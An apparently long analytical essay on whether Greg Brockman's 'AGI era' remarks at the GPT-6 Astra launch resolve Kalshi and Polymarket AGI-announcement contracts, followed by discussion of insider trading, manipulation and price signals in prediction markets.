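On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He also told reporters that he personally thought AGI had arrived. His remarks probably didn't satisfy either of Kalshi's contracts, because OpenAI published no claim to have achieved AGI. Polymarket's rule is more open to dispute, but No is still the better reading, because Brockman never said on the company's behalf that it had created AGI.

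### From Altman's forecast to Brockman's briefing

OpenAI's leaders had come close to claiming AGI before. In March 2026, according to AivoraAI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*, Altman told Forbes, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it". Microsoft's Nadella disagreed, and Altman later said he had meant "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". No holders could easily point to the words "or very close to it", and neither Kalshi nor Polymarket seems to have treated the remark as an announcement, since both still had open contracts on OpenAI in June.

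In late August, Altman told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that he would call AGI. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) described this as an estimate that the company would "declare AGI achieved internally" by December. Having such a system is different from declaring that AGI has been achieved, and even an internal declaration would help Yes holders only if OpenAI also made it public.

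Before Brockman's briefing, Altman had also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He suggested that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and said that declaring it would have no significance. If he believes that, he has little reason either to announce AGI formally or to take care not to.

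Brockman said something similar in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had originally expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, but that AGI had turned out to be a "blurry thing" that people defined for themselves.

He went further at the briefing, saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that anyone who wanted to call Astra the first AGI model could reasonably do so, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. He also said that if people looked back in a couple of years and asked when "AGI was created", the answer would be around this time and "might be about this model", according to a Wired report quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra*.

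Greg Brockman's most direct statement was "For me personally, I do think we're there", quoted in Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But he also said he would "leave it up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualified as AGI, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, meaning the old Microsoft clause, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes this exchange from The New Stack, a technology news site, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

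On Monday 7 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra's release.

### What OpenAI put in writing

OpenAI didn't claim AGI on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. It used the abbreviation only in the name of the ARC-AGI tests, and described Astra as the world's most intelligent and best-aligned model. The closest it came to Brockman's language was a quotation from Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI about one era ending and another beginning. The quotation was in a section on scientific discovery and didn't mention AGI.

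A launch post on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, does use the full term, describing the phased release as "helping ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". This phrase is OpenAI's mission statement, which the company used long before anyone there claimed to have built AGI. A Yes holder could argue that releasing Astra serves this purpose only if Astra is AGI, but a company can prepare for AGI before building it.

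OpenAI probably left AGI out of the launch page on purpose. When Stratechery's interviewer remarked that the announcement was "very matter of fact", Brockman replied that his team spent a lot of time thinking about how to present its work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI also didn't publish a score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving out the score, but it would probably have included it if it were trying to claim AGI under its Charter by showing that Astra outperformed people at most such work.

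The ARC-AGI scores aren't a claim of AGI either, although traders had already argued about whether such scores counted when OpenAI presented o3. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup OpenAI had adjusted and 66% with the standard one. On launch day, Brockman posted that the test was "now saturated", which is a statement about the test rather than about AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was "not claiming" that Astra was AGI.

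### The statements against the contracts

The table applies the most natural reading of each rule to each statement. Manifold's question covered only 2025, so a statement from September 2026 could not count. Its wording is still a useful comparison because it named Brockman as someone whose claim would count.

| Statement | Polymarket, OpenAI | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company | Manifold's 2025 wording |
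|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forecast to TIME | No | No | No | No |
| Altman: AGI is "sort of" here, or "close, at least" | No | No | No | Probably No |
| Brockman: "Welcome to the AGI era" | Probably No | Probably No | Probably No | Up to the author |
| Brockman: "For me personally, I do think we're there" | Open to dispute | Probably No | Probably No | Probably Yes |
| OpenAI's launch page | No | No | No | No |
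| Huang: "AGI has arrived" | No | No | No | No |

Polymarket requires an announcement by OpenAI or an "official representative". Brockman almost certainly is one, because he is the company's president and co-founder and was presenting its main product to reporters. It is less clear whether he was representing OpenAI when he began a sentence with "For me personally". A central banker who says at the bank's own press conference that she personally would cut interest rates hasn't announced a cut.

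The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI can't make AGI real by announcing it, as a central bank can with a rate cut. With no agreed test for AGI, even an official claim would partly be an opinion about what the term means. But an official claim would commit the company, and investors, regulators and customers could ask OpenAI to defend it. OpenAI can say that Brockman, its president, was giving his own view.

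It is also unclear whom Brockman meant by "we". Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, while TechRepublic reported that he believed the industry had entered the AGI era. Only Axios' version would be a claim about OpenAI's own achievement.

"Welcome to the AGI era" has the same problem, because Brockman didn't explicitly claim that OpenAI had built AGI. An airline executive could likewise welcome passengers to the jet age without claiming that the airline had built a jet. Listeners still had good reason to infer that OpenAI had built AGI, since Brockman was talking about his own company's model.

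### The argument over Polymarket's rule

A Yes holder could point to something in the briefing for almost every part of Polymarket's rule. An official representative spoke at an official event and said "we're there". He also used the word "created", as the rule does, and linked it to an OpenAI model. The rule lets a representative make the announcement, so it shouldn't matter that OpenAI left it off the launch page.

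She also has a good answer to the exchange about a formal declaration, which Polymarket has never required. Brockman explained that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract, which is a reason to skip a formal procedure. He didn't say that OpenAI lacked AGI, and he had just given reporters the impression that OpenAI had it.

A No holder would reply that no single remark meets all of the rule's requirements. The remark that uses "created" is a guess about what people will think in a few years, and Brockman qualified it with "might". "We're there" is more confident, but he presented it as his own view and didn't say that OpenAI had created anything. A reader would have to combine the two remarks and drop the qualifications from both to get "OpenAI has created AGI".

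Brockman also invited readers to decide for themselves. A company announcing a takeover doesn't leave the public to decide whether it has bought the other firm. When a reporter gave Brockman an easy chance to say that OpenAI was declaring AGI, he talked about contracts and missions instead.

The No argument is stronger because the rule depends on what the representative announced, not on what he appears to believe. But the Yes argument is reasonable enough that a vote by UMA's token holders would have been hard to predict without a clarification from Polymarket.

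### Kalshi and Huang's post

Kalshi's OpenAI contract is easier to apply because it names OpenAI as the only source for verification, and OpenAI's launch page contained no announcement of AGI. The best argument for Yes is that the contract's certified title uses the word "claim", since Brockman came closer to claiming AGI than to announcing it. Kalshi would still have to accept reporters' accounts of a briefing as information from OpenAI.

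Axios wrote that Brockman believed OpenAI had "reached AGI". "Reached" is one of the four verbs that Kalshi's any-company rule accepts, but it was the reporter's word. The rule's list of excluded phrases doesn't include "AGI era", but the company must still claim AGI officially and explicitly.

Huang's post doesn't count because the rule covers a company that announces its own achievement. The post is more definite than anything Brockman said, and Nvidia easily qualifies as a company, but Huang was crediting OpenAI's model, not claiming that Nvidia had achieved AGI. He also can't make the announcement for OpenAI, even though Nvidia is its supplier and major partner.

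Several experts doubted that Astra was AGI, though the contracts don't depend on whether they are right. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that there were trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

### How reporters retold it

Polymarket's rule also allows "a consensus of credible reporting" as evidence, so the coverage matters in its own right. Siegler predicted that every headline would be "Welcome to the AGI era". Three of the six outlets below did put "AGI era" in their headlines, but they disagreed about who had made the claim:

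| Outlet | Whose claim, according to the headline | What the article adds |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | OpenAI's | Brockman gave a personal belief and left users to decide |
| Gizmodo | OpenAI's | OpenAI was "not quite declaring AGI" |
| The Next Web | Brockman's | He told reporters that Astra qualified, but left the decision to readers |
| TechRepublic | Brockman's | He believed the industry had entered the AGI era |
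| Android Authority | One of OpenAI's founders' | OpenAI "isn't officially calling this AGI" |
| Fortune | No AGI claim in the headline | Brockman thought it reasonable to call Astra the first |

The articles support only the conclusion that OpenAI's president thinks AGI is here, though someone who read just the headlines could easily conclude that OpenAI had announced it. Android Authority and Gizmodo explicitly stop short of reporting a company announcement. The contract requires OpenAI to announce that it has created AGI, and the coverage shows no consensus that it did.

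Reporters gradually made Brockman's words sound more definite. He told them he thought "we're there" and that readers could decide for themselves. The Next Web summarised this as Brockman saying that Astra "qualifies" as AGI, and wrote in its headline that he "says AGI has arrived". Each version fairly shortens the one before, but a trader who relied on the headline would miss the qualification that makes No the better reading. Latent Space similarly turned Altman's forecast about a system into a forecast about a declaration.

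Gizmodo thought OpenAI had come about as close as it could to announcing AGI without doing so, and connected the publicity with the company's planned share listing. Brockman may have just been speaking loosely, as people often do when they answer questions. Either way, OpenAI got headlines about AGI without having to defend an official claim to have achieved it.

The contracts allow for only an announcement or no announcement, but Brockman found an advantageous position in between. If a hedged statement already brings most of the publicity, OpenAI has less reason to make the explicit claim needed for a Yes resolution, so the briefing may have made that claim less likely. It could also have made it more likely, because the public has now heard OpenAI's president say "we're there", and an official claim would be a smaller step than it was in August.

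### What traders made of it

The available prices don't show how traders reacted on the day of the briefing. The nearest dated prices for the OpenAI contracts are from June, more than two months earlier. The first useful prices after the briefing are from 21 September, when Kalshi's contract covering any company stood at 3 cents for an announcement before October 2026 and 12 cents for one before January 2027.

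If traders had expected Kalshi to accept Brockman's remarks, both prices would have been close to $1, because a statement made on 3 September would meet both deadlines. The contracts were also still listed 18 days after the briefing. Kalshi normally settles soon after a qualifying event, so it apparently had not counted the briefing as one.

The two prices also allow a rough estimate of how likely traders thought Kalshi was to eventually accept the September statements. If a new qualifying announcement was equally likely on every remaining day of the year, prices of 3 and 12 cents fit about a 2% chance that Kalshi would accept the statements and a 10% chance of a new announcement by the end of December. About 1 of the 3 cents comes from the possibility of a new announcement in the last days of September.

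The 2% price is too low to read as a literal probability. Cheap shares on Kalshi have tended to be overpriced, and if the last trade took place before 3 September, the displayed price can't reflect how traders interpreted the briefing. Other deadlines in the same contract had contradictory prices that day, so at least some of the quotes were unreliable.

These prices suggest a No for the October contract, but its final settlement is unconfirmed. There is also no confirmed report that anyone proposed Yes on Polymarket because of the briefing, or that either venue issued a clarification about it. Even if nobody proposed Yes, that would be weak evidence of what traders thought, because the bond is large compared with most traders' bets and most Yes holders probably aren't approved proposers.

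If Polymarket's question is still open at its 31 December deadline, a trader holding Yes shares can cite the September briefing to challenge a proposed No resolution.

Altman's forecast to TIME has the same deadline. Suppose a trader gave it a 50% chance of coming true and accepted Kalshi's 12% chance that any company would announce AGI by then. She would have to believe that if OpenAI built a system Altman considered AGI, there was at most a 24% chance of an announcement that satisfied Kalshi. That is low for a company whose chief executive had just made the forecast publicly, but he had also said that declaring AGI wouldn't matter.

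## Can people inside a lab profit from an announcement or cause one?

Someone at OpenAI who knows that an AGI announcement is coming can buy Yes shares before the price rises. Someone who drafts or delivers the announcement may also be able to word it to satisfy a contract. The known insider cases at technology companies involve product launches and other corporate secrets. The AGI contracts of mid-2026 were too small to make an insider rich, and small enough that almost anyone could have moved their prices.

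### Betting on company secrets

In early 2026, OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

WIRED also reported an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, of bets on OpenAI events since March 2023. The analysis flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, based on account age, trading history and bet size. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet $309,486 on the right outcome. This is suspicious but doesn't prove that anyone leaked the date, since a rumour can also attract new traders. To judge how strong the evidence is, one would need to know how many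 new wallets placed large bets on launches and lost.

The case at Google is better documented. On 27 May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. The bets covered 25 outcomes in Google's "Year in Search" rankings for 2025. Like the AGI contracts, these markets paid according to what a company published.

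Google said that Spagnuolo had used "a tool available to all employees" (OPB, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026). OpenAI could presumably keep an AGI announcement to a smaller group at first, but lawyers, web designers, press staff, business partners and whoever loads the post onto the website would eventually have to see it. Outsiders have come under suspicion in other markets. A KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, 2026). Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that investigators are examining whether a teleprompter operator for President Trump bet on speeches he had seen in advance.

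People inside a lab have more profitable things to bet on than AGI. The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. Trading on Polymarket's AGI question had reached only $78,000 by June 2026, and the 13 wallets that bet on the browser spent four times that amount. An insider who bought every Yes share on offer in June would have earned at most about $61,000.

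On most days, people inside OpenAI probably know that nobody plans to announce AGI, and that information is worth even less. Spending $9,139, the market's entire liquidity, on No shares at 88 cents would have earned about $1,250 by the end of the year.

### Who is allowed to trade

OpenAI forbids its employees to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, but it doesn't ban every bet on the company. The gun maker Smith & Wesson bans its staff from making any bet connected with Smith & Wesson, according to Intelligize. A total ban is easier to enforce because the employer only has to show that the employee placed the bet, not what they knew at the time.

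Semafor asked more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other businesses about their policies, and its *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported in March 2026 that many companies had no explicit rule on such trading. Intelligize pointed out that Anthropic's proposed limits on how employees sell its shares after a listing wouldn't cover bets on when it releases a model. They wouldn't cover bets on an AGI announcement either.

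According to the rules that Solflare reproduces, Kalshi's any-company contract bars trading by employees of its "Source Agencies" and by anyone who holds material non-public information about the event. The sources include news organisations, so a Reuters reporter can't trade even without inside information. The list also includes "company", which presumably means the company making the announcement, since a literal reading would bar anyone with a job at any company.

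Polymarket updated the rules for both its offshore site and its US exchange on 23 March 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026)). Traders may not use confidential information if doing so would violate a "duty or obligation of trust or confidence" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Polymarket Updates Rulebook to Block Insider Bets*), or use a tip from someone they know to be under such a duty. Polymarket (2026) also bars anyone with "authority or influence sufficient to affect the outcome" from trading.

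Federal liability also depends on a breach of duty, so knowing more than other traders is not an offence in itself. According to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), prosecutors in the Google case argue that Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibit trading swaps, a class of derivative, on material non-public information obtained in breach of a duty.

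The table shows how the rules would probably apply to five invented traders. The last column assumes that prosecutors are right about the law.

| Trader | Kalshi, any company | Polymarket | Federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI press officer who knows the date of an announcement | Barred | Barred | Illegal |
| OpenAI engineer who knows of no plans | Barred, if OpenAI counts as a source | Allowed | Legal |
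| Reuters reporter briefed in confidence | Barred | Barred | Probably illegal |
| Stranger who overhears two executives on a train | Barred | Probably allowed | Probably legal |
| Executive who can decide whether to announce | Barred | Barred | Illegal if it breaches a duty to OpenAI |

Kalshi is stricter about the stranger on the train because its rule depends on what a trader knows, however they learned it. But the rule is hard to enforce against someone with no visible connection to OpenAI.

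### Whether an AGI bet is a swap

Prosecutors can use the Commodity Exchange Act in this way only if event contracts are swaps. The statute's definition of a swap includes contracts that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", as the CFTC quotes it in its June 2026 proposal. On 2 September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that such a broad reading could turn a charity raffle into a financial instrument. They also argued that the United States had no authority over an Italian citizen in Zurich who bet on a foreign platform, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

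A court may answer the question sooner in the case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors argue that the contracts he bet on were "inherently economic" and count as swaps even under the test used by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court (Tupikova (2026), in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). On 7 December, the issue was still undecided and Van Dyke was about to stand trial in New York (Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

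An OpenAI employee in California would have a weaker defence than Spagnuolo. She couldn't say that she lived abroad. An AGI announcement also has more obvious economic consequences than the name of the year's most-searched person, since it could change the value of OpenAI and its suppliers.

Prosecutors could also charge her with wire fraud, which doesn't require the bet to be a swap. They would have to show that she used her employer's confidential information to obtain money or property. Debevoise notes that the Google complaint specifically describes the commercial value of the search data, though Spagnuolo's lawyers deny that the data had any. The date of an AGI announcement would probably be valuable to a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

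### Five words on an earnings call

The closest precedent for causing an outcome is from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. On 30 October 2025, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended a quarterly earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words people would say during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Armstrong said he had been "a little distracted" by tracking the market. DL News put Coinbase's value at $90 billion, about a million times the amount bet.

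Reading the list carried almost no risk for Coinbase because Armstrong could say "staking" without claiming anything that would change investors' view of the company. To resolve to "yes," an AGI contract requires a claim that the company might have to defend.

Polymarket's AGI question had attracted a similar amount of money by June. OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion in November. If a false claim reduced that value by just 0.01%, shareholders would lose $125 million, about 2,000 times the $61,000 a trader could have won in June. OpenAI may have other reasons to claim AGI too early, but the winnings from a bet are too small to be one.

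An individual employee faces a different calculation, because she would keep the winnings while other shareholders bore almost all of the loss. If a false claim reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, an employee with $1 million in shares would lose $10,000. Her loss would exceed $61,000 only if she held more than $6.1 million in shares. The market is protected because few employees can speak for OpenAI, and those who can would risk their careers and possibly prosecution for less than many of them earn in a year.

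Influencing a statement that OpenAI already planned to make would be easier. A copywriter could change "AGI-level" to "AGI" in a launch post, which might turn a No into a Yes on Kalshi's any-company contract. Brockman could have told reporters "OpenAI has created AGI" instead of "For me personally, I do think we're there", and most listeners would hardly have noticed the difference. Someone holding No shares could persuade colleagues to remove a claim from a draft. That would look like ordinary caution, and nobody outside the company would know the claim had been there.

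An employee with access to OpenAI's social media account could post "We have achieved AGI". OpenAI would probably delete the post within minutes and deny it. Someone holding No shares would then have a strong argument that the company had never announced AGI, but on Polymarket they might have to make that argument to UMA's voters.

The venues' rules only cover trading, so an executive who doesn't bet, or tell anyone else to, can say whatever he likes. Armstrong could read out another list of words without breaking these rules. If Altman really thinks that declaring AGI would have no significance, he may be more willing than other chief executives to do it as a joke. But Polymarket US's *Market Integrity* says you shouldn't buy shares in a market on whether a political candidate will drop out if the candidate encourages you to. Under the same rule, Altman's friends couldn't buy Yes shares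 at his suggestion.

### Pushing the price without an announcement

Moving the price of an AGI contract costs far less than causing an announcement. The No buyer who may have pushed Polymarket's price down in May spent only about $2,770. Someone who wanted a headline such as "Traders see a one-in-three chance of AGI this year" could have bought Yes to push the price up. That buyer might be a trader hoping to resell at a higher price, or someone who wanted investors to think AGI was close.

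In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how long such distortions last. They placed bets that shifted prices at random in 817 markets on Manifold, then recorded the prices every hour. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading volume or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate.

In an earlier, more reassuring laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and Porter had people trade an asset whose value each knew only partly (*Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market*, 2006). In some sessions, they gave half the traders an extra incentive to push the price up. The other traders responded by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was as accurate as it was without manipulators.

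The AGI contracts look more like the markets that Rasooly and Rozzi found easy to manipulate. The AGI contracts have few traders, and the closest outside forecasts are about capability rather than announcements, so traders can't check the price against them directly. The traders studied in laboratory experiments had the money to correct a false price and learned the asset's value almost immediately, while someone correcting an AGI price may wait months to make a few hundred dollars.

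### Whether insiders improve the forecast

The argument for letting insiders trade is that their bets reveal what they know. If an OpenAI lawyer sees the final draft of Thursday's announcement on Monday and buys Yes shares until the price reaches 60 cents, everyone else learns that day that an announcement is probably coming. Prediction markets used to court people with inside information because those people provided a "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

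Whoever sells to the insider bears the cost. Suppose the chance of an announcement is 10%, and ordinary traders buy 100 Yes shares whether or not one is coming. Without insiders, a seller breaks even at 10 cents a share. If an insider also buys 100 shares, but only when an announcement is coming, the seller sells an average of 110 shares (10% × 200 + 90% × 100) and pays out an average of $20, so she has to charge about 18 cents a share to break even.

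Ordinary buyers would pay 18 cents for a share worth 10 cents. If they stop buying, only insiders are left, and the seller loses money at any price below $1. She will then stop offering shares, and the market will have no useful price for insiders to improve.

AGI contracts are especially vulnerable to losing traders who fear insiders, because so few people offer to trade them. If either of the two accounts setting Polymarket's AGI price in June had left for fear of trading against OpenAI's staff, the market might have stopped working. Insiders also add their information late. A lawyer who has seen a draft announcement can improve this week's forecast, but nobody at OpenAI knows what the company will announce in 2029. For readers who want a forecast years ahead, keeping ordinary traders in the market is probably more useful than learning about an announcement three days early.

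Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Kalshi caught a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast who had traded about $4,000 on contracts related to MrBeast's videos with "near-perfect" success. It fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years, Fortune (2026) reported. A long winning record makes an insider easier to spot, but an AGI insider may need only one trade, which looks much like a lucky guess.

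### What to make of a sudden rise

If the price of an OpenAI contract jumps from 12 to 30 cents with no public news, the cause could be an insider or a single enthusiast with a few thousand dollars. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an announcement in any given week, and that new accounts buy heavily in 30% of the weeks before a real announcement but in only 3% of other weeks. Seeing such buying would then raise the chance of an announcement that week from 1% to about 9%, so it would usually be a false alarm.

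Other traders can make the signal look stronger than it is by copying a bet. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group, studied accounts that made bets of at least $2,500 on Polymarket at odds of 35% or less, often just after opening. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the group found 152 such accounts that had bet on military events, and that they won 97.2% of the time on average. If the researchers chose accounts partly because they had made a profit, that rate would overstate how often similar bets will win in future. When one of these accounts bet on US strikes on Iran, two others copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000, so three large bets can reflect only one person's information.

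Polymarket's public record shows how much money caused the rise and whether it came from new accounts. Prices for other deadlines and on other venues also help. Someone who knows that OpenAI will explicitly announce AGI on Thursday has reason to buy every open contract on that announcement, because all of them should pay, whether the deadline is in 2027 or 2030. If only one price rises and the other contracts are still for sale at their old prices a day later, the cause is more likely to be one buyer than a leak.

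Contracts on OpenAI's next model are also worth checking because far more money is at stake in them. If they rise at the same time as the AGI contracts, traders may have heard about a launch and guessed that the company will call the new model AGI. OpenAI launched both GPT-5 and Astra without claiming in writing that either was AGI.
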